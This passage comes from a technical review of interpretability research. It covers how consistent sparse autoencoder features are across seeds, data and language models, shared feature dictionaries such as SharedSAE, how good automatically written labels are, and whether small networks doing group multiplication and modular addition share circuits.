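The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows results for one type of SAE on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Both cosines also at least 0.7 |
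|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

By then the SAEs had long been good at rebuilding activations. Ghosh and colleagues scored them by how well the language model predicts text from the rebuilt activations, where 1 means it predicts as well as it does from the originals. On average, SAEs of this type trained on 5 million tokens scored only 0.007 below the reference. Someone judging an SAE by this score alone would have no reason to suspect that its latents would change so much with more training.

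These figures measure the effect of the data, not the seed, and the SAEs may have started from the same initial values. In two of the paper's three example pairs, which come from a different type of SAE, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. With at least 16,000 positions, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. A shared start makes latents easier to match, so SAEs trained from separate seeds might have agreed even less.

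The same problem has affected other work. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They therefore think an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the shared seed. Two programs can similarly match because they contain the same copied file. The match between latents is real, but it is weak evidence of whether separate runs would converge.

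### Different latents in the same subspace

Two SAEs can disagree about every latent and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose that one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Each set consists of three directions at right angles to one another, so both span all of three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so the two dictionaries have no matching features if a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7.

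Sparsity sometimes determines which dictionary is better. The activation (3, 0, 0) needs only one latent from the first dictionary. The second would need strengths of 2, −1 and 2, and SAEs don't allow negative strengths. If many activations are like this one, training will favour the first dictionary. For the activation (1, 1, 1), both dictionaries use all three latents at strength 1, so neither is sparser. When most of the activity in a subspace is like this second one, the seed can determine which directions the SAE learns.

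Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability they found. Their unstable latents spanned a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and this subspace was similar from one seed to the next. They tested the explanation on artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the other 80 features almost every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane as a whole.

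The artificial data show that crowding features into a plane is enough to make latents unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents in GPT-2 may arise in other ways. The unstable latents' subspace in GPT-2 was also much larger than a plane. By their measure of effective dimension, it took up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Knowing that a latent lies somewhere in such a large subspace tells a researcher little about what the latent represents.

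A signature that stores one direction will therefore work for only some latents. For unstable latents, a catalogue could store the subspace instead, but a match would be less informative. It would be as if FLIRT could identify that a function came from the file-handling part of a library, but not whether it opens a file or deletes one.

Conversely, a latent may seem stable only because its subspace contains many latents, one of which happens to have a cosine above 0.7 with the stored direction. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the latents were active. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best matches was at most 0.03, so the matches were not just arbitrary neighbours.

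Lim and colleagues also found that one can predict, without training a second SAE, which latents will reappear. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Using neighbour closeness and five other statistics, their classifier ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M did so 77% of the time on GPT-2, after an adjustment for the different scale of the statistics. Someone building a catalogue could use such a classifier to decide which latents to store.

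### Removing a latent and its match

Even a close match in direction doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing in the network. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer and recorded how the network's output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from another SAE. The error of a pair is

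error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²,

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but is only half as large, for example, the pair just passes.

In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, no pair passed. Passing is thus strong evidence of a real correspondence, but pairs that match closely in direction often fail. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed.

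Li also worked out how much two latents differ in what they add to the layer itself:

layer error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*.

Here *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, *ρ* measures how well the latents' strengths agree across the image, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two latents with nearly the same direction (*c* = 0.95) and the same overall strength (*r* = 1) have a layer error of 0.67 if *ρ* is only 0.7. Using 0.25 as the limit for this error as well, Li correctly predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. On every set of images Li tried, one pair stayed under the layer limit but failed the full test. On the last set, which Li had not used before, its layer error was 0.18 and its output error was 0.45.

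These results suggest that a catalogue should store both a latent's direction and when it is active. Researchers could use the direction to find candidates quickly, compare activity to rule out most of the bad ones, and run the removal test on any match they intend to rely on.

Researchers can sometimes establish a general property of networks even when they can't match individual latents. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations and varies the network's seed and the SAE's seed separately. Between SAEs trained on the same network, matched latents had an average cosine of only about 0.35. But by one measure, causal effects were similarly localised across networks trained from different seeds.

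### Latents of different language models

Decoder directions from two language models cannot be compared directly, because each model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ran both models on the same text and paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. This method requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way.

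They then checked whether the paired latents were also arranged similarly in the two models. SVCCA, which measures how well a linear map can align the two sets of directions, was 0.70 for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA, a stricter score that measures whether latents far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Whole representations showed a similar pattern, with networks differing more in the exact distances between inputs than in which inputs were neighbours.

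The high SVCCA score applies only to a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens shared no word, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. This selection favoured latents that already seemed to have the same meaning, and the score doesn't measure the other 80%. Beating a random pairing is also easy, and shows only that the correlations contain real information about the arrangement, not that the two arrangements are the same.

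Groups of latents with related meanings often matched well too. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, while shuffled pairs from the same group scored 0.15. Latents for countries scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but 0.39 between two Gemma models, where the difference from shuffled pairs was not statistically significant.

Latents may have dropped out because the models differ, because the two SAEs divided the same features differently, or because of the filters, so the 20% is not an estimate of how many features the two models share. To separate these causes, one would have to apply the same procedure to several SAEs trained on a single model and count the remaining pairs. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models share some features, but that a notable fraction of latents are specific to one SAE.

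### More consistent dictionaries

If the SAE causes the instability, a better method should reduce it without any change to the network. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency and that high consistency is achievable. With suitable design choices, their TopK SAEs reached an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents on language model activations. This figure is an average, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the share of latents that pass a strict test, so the two results don't contradict each other.

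Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stability of latents differed greatly between types of SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In an older type, which limits activity with a penalty instead of a fixed *k*, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. But the older type explained only 83% of the variation in the activations, versus 89% for TopK. The researchers avoided this trade-off by collecting latents from many TopK SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. A catalogue for a single network could likewise store only latents that appeared in several runs.

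*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the problem lies in the encoder. An SAE's encoder estimates all the feature strengths in one quick step, and training then adjusts the dictionary using these estimates, which can be poor. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best strengths for each activation separately. On artificial data with known features, it recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including several where ordinary SAEs did badly. In these tests, methods that agreed more across seeds also tended to recover more of the true features.

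On four small vision and language models, the new method's matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The gain over the best SAE was larger for the latents' strengths, whose agreement across seeds was 13.3% higher. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the tool, though changing the encoder isn't the only way to reduce it.

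The new method was still less consistent on real networks than on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more features, some of them very rare, or may not be simple sums of a few directions. If they are not such sums, even a perfect tool might not find a single correct list of latents, and some of the instability would come from the network itself. The method is also slower to train, and they have not tested it on models with billions of parameters. Each of their comparisons used dictionaries trained on the same network. Greater consistency there reduces measurement error when comparing different networks, but it does not show how many features two networks share.

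## Feature dictionaries and labels shared by several language models

An SAE dictionary and its labels normally apply to only one network. To interpret a new language model this way, researchers have to train an SAE for each layer of interest, have another language model describe the latents, and check the descriptions. An SAE the size of the one Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B needs 131,000 descriptions for one layer. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call this repeated work a "transparency tax" and argue that the current approach can't keep up with the release of new models.

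Makers of signature files need to label the functions in each build of a library only once. Several research groups have tried to save work in the same way for language models, by labelling one feature dictionary and then finding a way to use it to interpret new models.

### Translating a labelled dictionary

Puri and colleagues started from a labeled SAE, which they call a Concept Atlas. In most of their tests, this SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They ran Gemma and a new model on the same 500,000 sentences. Because the two models split text into tokens differently, they kept only the highest value that each latent and each neuron reached in each sentence. This produced two tables with one row per sentence. Table *C* contains the activations of the atlas latents, and table *S* contains those of the new model's neurons.

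They then looked for the matrix *T* that best turns one table into the other:

minimise ‖*S* − *CT*ᵀ‖², subject to *TT*ᵀ = *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is the orthogonal Procrustes method. The condition means that the rows of *T* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the map can turn the space but can't stretch it. Each row describes one neuron of the new model as a mixture of atlas latents.

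Suppose the atlas had only two latents, for chess and for dreams, and the new model had two neurons with the rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The chess column is then 0.8 for the first neuron and −0.6 for the second. A researcher looking for chess in the new model would start with the first neuron, and could steer the model towards chess by adding the direction (0.8, −0.6) to its activations. The researcher doesn't have to train an SAE on the new model or collect texts about chess.

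Puri and colleagues checked, for 100 random atlas latents, whether the sentences that activated each latent in Gemma also scored high on the translated direction in the new model. The average precision, which is 1 if all the right sentences rank first, was between 0.36 and 0.49 for models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama families, compared with 0.046 by chance. The translated directions capture the concepts, but many other sentences also score high on them.

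A search for individual neurons worked much better. For each of 454 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers had a language model write 20 sentences that fitted the neuron's label. They ran these sentences through Gemma and its SAE, averaged the latent strengths, translated the result and used it to rank Llama's neurons. The right neuron almost always ranked first, and the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97.

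However, they had discarded neurons without a reliable label and neurons that their own sentences failed to activate most strongly. The paper's chance level of 0.015 matches a random ranking of 454 candidates, so it seems that each neuron was ranked only against the other selected ones, rather than all 14,336 in the layer. The right answer was always among a limited set of candidates, as in the function searches that Gagnon and colleagues ran.

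Results on the same test depend heavily on the translation method. Ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space, scored 0.85 when fitted on 10,000 sentences but only 0.03 when fitted on 500,000. Someone who tried only regression on the full data might have concluded that Gemma and Llama have little in common.

Puri and colleagues scored steering on a scale where 0 means it made no difference and 100 means every generated text expressed the chosen concept. Translated directions applied to five layers at once scored 24 in GPT-2 and 85 in Llama, while random directions in the same layers scored less than 2. In a separate comparison on single layers of Llama, translated directions averaged 32 and directions computed from example texts in Llama itself averaged 38. These scores use the best of ten steering strengths and don't penalise incoherent text.

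Puri and colleagues say their method reduces the cost of interpreting a new model by a factor of 10 to 100, but they don't report measured costs. The saving is plausible, since fitting the map took about 15 million tokens, while training and labelling an SAE typically takes billions. However, the map produces a direction for every latent in the atlas, even if the new model doesn't represent the corresponding property, whereas FLIRT leaves a function unnamed when nothing matches.

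### Moving an SAE to a larger model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transfer the SAE itself from one model to another. For pairs of models from the same family, such as GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, they train one map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's and another in the opposite direction. Each map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. Training also penalises the maps if applying one and then the other changes the activation.

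Stitching tests such a map by running the lower layers of one model, translating the activation, and running the upper layers of the other model on the result to produce a prediction. GPT-2 small stitched to GPT-2 medium had a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Stitching Gemma 2 2B and 9B together gave a loss of 3.28, noticeably worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

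To use a small model's SAE on the larger model, one maps the larger model's activation into the small model's space, applies the SAE, and maps the result back. Multiplying the matrices combines these three steps into a single new SAE with the same list of latents. This SAE is worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its directions can only lie in the part of the larger model's space that the small model's activations map to.

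An SAE transferred from another model is a good starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation when they started from the SAE of Pythia-70M, even counting the computation needed for the maps. The latents also rotated less during this training than those that started from random directions. They did rotate, though, so anyone who wanted to keep the old labels would have to check them again.

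The researchers also examined which latents transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They called a latent structural if it was active on all versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This is inconvenient for a catalogue, because an analyst will usually care more about a text's content than its structure.

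A latent can also gain a new role when it is transferred to another model. One latent in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Chen and colleagues found that after the transfer to GPT-2 medium, it switched off a head there too, but it also had the opposite effect, for reasons they could not explain. The old label would still be correct but would leave out this second effect.

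### A common space for several models

A separate map for every pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows, since ten models already form 45 pairs. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects each model to a common 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has one linear map into the space and one out of it, and all models share two small networks that organise the space. Training on four models brings their activations for the same text close together while preserving enough information to reconstruct the original activations. The researchers then freeze the space, so adding a new model requires training only its own two maps.

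Tools built in the common space can then work on all connected models. Kim and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, for nine properties such as toxicity and sentiment. On the four original models, the probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96.6% of the time on average. On OLMo-2-7B, which was connected later, the same probes averaged 95.9% without adjustment. One probe, for bias, did clearly worse on OLMo, scoring 85.3% compared with 95.6% to 98.8% on the original models.

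They also trained one SAE in the common space, with 32 latents active at a time. When two models read the same text, they shared about 24 of the 32 active latents, and this held for OLMo too. Since training places the models' activations for the same text close together, the overlap shows that the common space works on new text, but doesn't measure how similar the models' own features are.

Kim and colleagues also left out incompatible models. They learned a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and used it to pick out the right text from 4,096 possibilities. Each candidate succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and they kept only the successful ones, so the good results apply only to compatible models. The check is still useful because it needs no labels and shows in advance whether a catalogue is worth trying on a new model.

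In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a sparse dictionary on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attached a fifth by fitting only a decoder. They then measured how much each model's predictions changed when activations rebuilt from the dictionary replaced the real ones. When Mistral was the fifth model, the change was 0.43, about the same as for OLMo-2 (0.44), which was one of the training models. When Qwen2.5 was the fifth, the change was 1.25, compared with about 0.18 when it was one of the four training models. A dictionary can therefore fit one new model and not another, even if the two have similar sizes and uses.

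In this design, only the reference models determine which latents are active on a text. The new model's decoder shows just how strongly each latent contributes to rebuilding that model's activations, so an analyst has to keep running the reference models.

### Training one dictionary on four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers. Each model can use the dictionary on its own.

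The method first finds positions where all four models have processed exactly the same text. One model may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". An algorithm compares the next token from each model. If the tokens don't contain the same text, it adds a token to whichever model's piece is shortest and repeats this until all four pieces match. One token per model was enough in 93% of cases. The researchers then take each model's activation at the last token of its piece. They collected 4 million such positions from educational web pages.

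Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of 32,768 latents. Latent 500 therefore has different directions in Qwen3 and Gemma but needs only one label.

For each position, the method selects the 128 latents that all four models will use. Simply adding up the strengths would let the model with the largest activations decide. Suppose there are two models and three latents, only one of which can be selected:

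| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Plain sum | 0.6 | 60.8 | 80 |
| Sum after scaling each row to length 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The plain sum selects latent 3, which model A doesn't use. After scaling, model B's row becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the sum selects latent 2, which both models use. The scaling affects only the selection, so model A still uses latent 2 at strength 0.8 and model B at strength 60 to rebuild their activations. When Ognev and colleagues left out the scaling, Gemma had 93% of the influence on the selection.

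Training also requires each model's strengths to rebuild the other models' activations. For instance, the method rescales the strengths from Qwen3 and passes them through Gemma's decoder, and the result should resemble Gemma's activation for the same text. This would fail if latent 500 stood for plurals in Qwen3 and months in Gemma, so training pushes each latent towards the same meaning in all models.

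Finally, in half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. This prepares the encoders to work alone, since an analyst usually wants to run only the model under study. When Gemma selected latents by itself, its explained variance was 0.73 with these steps, but fell to 0.16 in an early, smaller experiment without them.

### How well the shared dictionary works

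Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with a separate SAE for each model and with two earlier shared dictionaries, USAE and SPARC. In USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all models decode it. SPARC selects latents jointly across the models but discards the overall size of their activations. The table shows averages over the four models, each working alone. In the right-hand column, 1 means a model predicts text as well from the rebuilt activations as from the originals, and 0 means it does no better than with a constant average activation.

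| Dictionary | Explained variance | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |

SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the explained variance of the separate SAEs. SPARC's low average is mostly due to Gemma, where it scored 0.25. Both earlier methods come from work on images or on images combined with text, so they may have been at a disadvantage here.

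When 128 latents were selected separately for each model at a position, an average of 59 were common to all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. A typical latent's strengths in two models had a correlation of 0.79. When the researchers trained separate SAEs and paired each latent with its best match in another model, the typical correlation was 0.43. Two SAEs trained on the same model, Qwen3, from different seeds reached only 0.77. Joint training thus avoids much of the seed dependence that makes separate dictionaries hard to compare.

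This agreement partly results from the training method. SharedSAE trains the models to use the same latents at related strengths, and then measures whether they do. Separate SAEs have no such training, so the comparison between 0.79 and 0.43 favours the shared dictionary. In an early run, leaving out the requirement to rebuild other models' activations reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

Ognev and colleagues acknowledged the problem and looked for evidence that doesn't depend on how the latents were selected. They compared how the latents' decoder directions are arranged in different models. The SVCCA score was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the stricter RSA score was 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. These scores support a real correspondence, but a much looser one than the correlations of activity suggest. On Wikipedia, which was not in the training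 text, the typical correlation of strengths fell only slightly, to 0.72.

Some individual latents are convincing examples of shared features. Latent 8319 is active on about 50 of every 100,000 tokens, and its 15 strongest activations are at the same positions in all four models, each on the word "free". A label based only on Llama would also be correct for Qwen3, OLMo and Gemma.

### Attaching new models

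To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder and a decoder for that model. The original models select the latents during half of this training, and the new model alone selects them during the other half. Training took between 45 and 67 minutes on one graphics card for the models whose times they reported, all with about 1 to 2 billion parameters. It also required the original models' activations on the same text.

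The researchers attached three models that were not part of the original training. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 100.6% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. This is the easiest case, since the model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and inherited most of its features. Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, which is not a fine-tuned version of any of the four original models, reached 101.0%. Qwen3.5-2B reached 97.2%, although three quarters of its layers use a different form of attention from the one in the original models. If Qwen3.5-2B never selected latents alone during training, it reached less than half of its own SAE's score when it later had to select them alone.

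The researchers also tried simpler ways of attaching a model to the same dictionary. When they left Gemma out of the original training, their full method reached 98.4% of the separate SAE's explained variance. A linear map in the style of Atlas-Alignment reached 69%, and fitting only a decoder, as Wu and Che do, reached 80%. The simpler methods may be good enough for finding or steering towards a concept, but they lose much more of what the new model represents.

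The latents of attached models were active in the same places as those of the original models, with typical correlations of about 0.78. This is better evidence that the old labels fit the new model than high explained variance, because a decoder could rebuild activations well from latents that mean something slightly different. Ognev and colleagues compared meanings directly for only six latents, which they had selected because they represented a recognisable concept in all four original models.

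Even these six are not perfectly clear. One is labeled "epistemic hedging", and most of its published examples contain words such as "perhaps" or "may". But the strongest example for Llama, at least as printed, is a plain statement about steel plant workers.

### How good the labels are

Ognev and colleagues systematically tested labels on 100 latents in the four original models, or about 400 combinations of label and model. A language model wrote one label for each latent from the texts that activated it most. The researchers then scored each label on four qualities. Clarity measures whether the label is specific and unambiguous. Responsiveness measures whether the latent's activity follows the concept the label describes, and purity measures whether the latent is active only on that concept. Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent's strength changes the model's behaviour in the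 way the label implies.

The researchers required a clarity of at least 0.9 before they took the other scores seriously, and only 10.6% of the combinations reached it. The table gives the average scores of these clear labels and the range for the four separate SAEs.

| | SharedSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear combinations | 10.6% | 4.1–10.2% |
| Responsiveness | 0.64 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Purity | 0.46 | 0.37–0.45 |
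| Faithfulness | 0.28 | 0.32–0.41 |

Separate SAEs did no better, so sharing the dictionary is evidently not why good labels are rare. The difference in faithfulness was not statistically significant, but the shared dictionary had about 40 clear combinations, so only a large difference would have been significant.

Labels that were clear in at least one model were usually fairly clear in the others too. Their clarity averaged 0.85 across all four models, though this average includes the models in which they had already been judged clear. Their faithfulness was only 0.21.

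A second test gave a far more favourable result. The researchers labelled 90 latents separately from each model's own examples, and for 88 of them all four labels described the same concept. But most of the 90 came from a group chosen because all the models used them at similar strengths. The labels could also agree and still be wrong, for instance if the same misleading examples produced all four. The test is therefore better evidence that the latents correspond across models than that the labels are right.

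The latents' behavior was less similar across models. For each latent, Ognev and colleagues calculated one score for its effect on the model's output and another for its relation to the input. Between pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.48 for the output scores and 0.52 for the input scores. They also strengthened each of 280 latents and listed the 30 words or word pieces that became more likely. For a typical latent, the overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This somewhat understates the similarity, since a latent for rock layers, for example, made "sedimentary" more likely in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words more likely in Qwen3.

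Steering by strengthening the latent for rock layers made all four models write about geology. Latents for religion, war reporting and nutrition each steered three of the four models toward their topic. Latents for the names of months, large quantities and the years in citations had no such effect in any model. They respond to certain words but don't make the model produce them.

The experiments are limited in scope. All four original models are small, the text is in English, and the main results come from a single depth in each model, about 85% of the way through. Ognev and colleagues also found two latents for the word "United", so the dictionary contains fewer concepts than latents.

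### Names from a library and names from a guess

A library function's name comes from its programmers, so signature matching gives a wrong name only when the match is wrong. A shared feature dictionary can also give a wrong name because the label itself is wrong. If 95% of the matches between models and 60% of the labels were correct, and the errors were independent, 57% of the names given to features in a new model would be correct.

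Some of the published labels are also too vague for an analyst to tell latents apart. Latents 2727 and 20781 both have the shared label "word-initial uppercase fragment". When the language model was given only Llama's examples of latent 20781, it produced the label "class or gourmet".

Wu and Che treat automatically written labels as hypotheses and test them with new examples, with prompts that differ only in the relevant property, and with interventions in the model. Such testing is more worthwhile when models share a dictionary, because one well-tested label can serve every attached model, while a wrong label will mislead the analysts of all of them. One remedy is to show only the labels that pass a strict test and leave the other latents unnamed, as sigmake does with functions it can't tell apart. At the clarity threshold that Ognev and colleagues used, about nine tenths of the combinations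 they tested would have no name.

Even a correct label is usually less informative than a function name. An analyst who sees fopen knows that the program is opening a file. When a latent labeled "month names" is active, the analyst knows that the text probably mentions a month, but still has to find out what the model does with that information.

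## Whether different networks use the same circuits

To find out what a network does with a feature, researchers look for the circuit that uses it and change parts of that circuit to see how the output changes. If separately trained networks used the same circuits, a catalogue could record what each part does as well as how to recognise it. Researchers first examined whether networks share circuits in small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where they could compare the network's method with known solutions.

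### Networks that combine shuffles

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, networks follow common principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

Their networks learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group. One of the groups consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and the network has to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two given ones done one after the other. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to every shuffle *a* so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. There are several ways to do this. In one, each matrix is a single number, 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for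 the rest. Another uses four-by-four matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and gives each possible answer *c* the score

trace(ρ(*ab*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the network they studied most closely, ablating the directions for ρ(*ab*) in the four-by-four matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing. Ablating the directions for ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) at the same point made no difference.

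They found signs of this algorithm in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, which supports weak universality. But 50 networks trained from different seeds on the shuffles of five objects varied in which kinds of matrices they used and how many. This is evidence against strong universality, but a catalogue of the possible kinds could still work, just as a tool can recognise whichever functions a program links from a library if someone has described the whole library.

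### A rival explanation of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and explained them differently. In their account, neurons respond to sets of shuffles called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put object 1 in position 5. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and position hold is enough to identify any shuffle of five objects. Each neuron adds a number for one input shuffle to a number for the other, and the two cancel if and only if the combined shuffle belongs to the neuron's set. On this account, the networks multiply matrices only in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

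This account predicts that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. A ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so its output is the same for a negative sum as for a true zero. That matters if the network only needs to detect whether the sum is zero. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy was 100% and the loss, already tiny, fell further.

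Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues proved that a network that counts shared cosets would also produce scores that correlate with the trace formula. The two accounts also differ on how many circuits there are. Some coset circuits line up with one kind of matrix in one training run and with another kind in the next, and these count as different circuits only on the matrix account.

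*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) describes a stricter test of such explanations. Researchers build an idealised network from the explanation, calculate how far it scores right answers above wrong ones, and put a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. If the explanation is good, this proves a minimum accuracy for the real network. A third account, related to both earlier ones, gave meaningful guarantees for most of the trained networks, while the coset account had gaps that made it hard to turn into a proof. It took several attempts to explain a network with one hidden layer, even though researchers could test it on every possible input, which they cannot do with a language model.

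### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, is a simpler case. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small network solves it by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and described an alternative, the Pizza algorithm.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

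The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The coordinates of 10 are (0.50, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1), so their average is (0.25, 0.07). This point lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, the position of 1 again. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, the average is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195°. Doubling this gives 390°, which is the same position as 30°. The averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre.

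The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. The weakness also gives researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. For inputs *a* and *b*, the score of a possible answer *c* on one circle is

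Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 0.97 for 6 + 7, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and zero for 1 + 7.

Zhong and colleagues compared networks that add numbers modulo 59. In one network, they held constant the attention mechanism, the part that combines information from the two inputs. When they isolated a single circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock.

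*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition in which the numbers formed a circle, so the circle is a highly reproducible feature. If Zhong and colleagues are right, however, finding the circle in a network doesn't reveal how that network adds.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they took the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons that use the same circle, and examined the inputs to each group. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, these inputs formed a filled disc, as one would expect from averaging two points. A true Clock would produce only the edge of the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in training. The networks'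 outputs still differ, however, since by Zhong and colleagues' measure, the distance between the two input numbers affected the scores of the supposed Clock much less than those of the Pizza.

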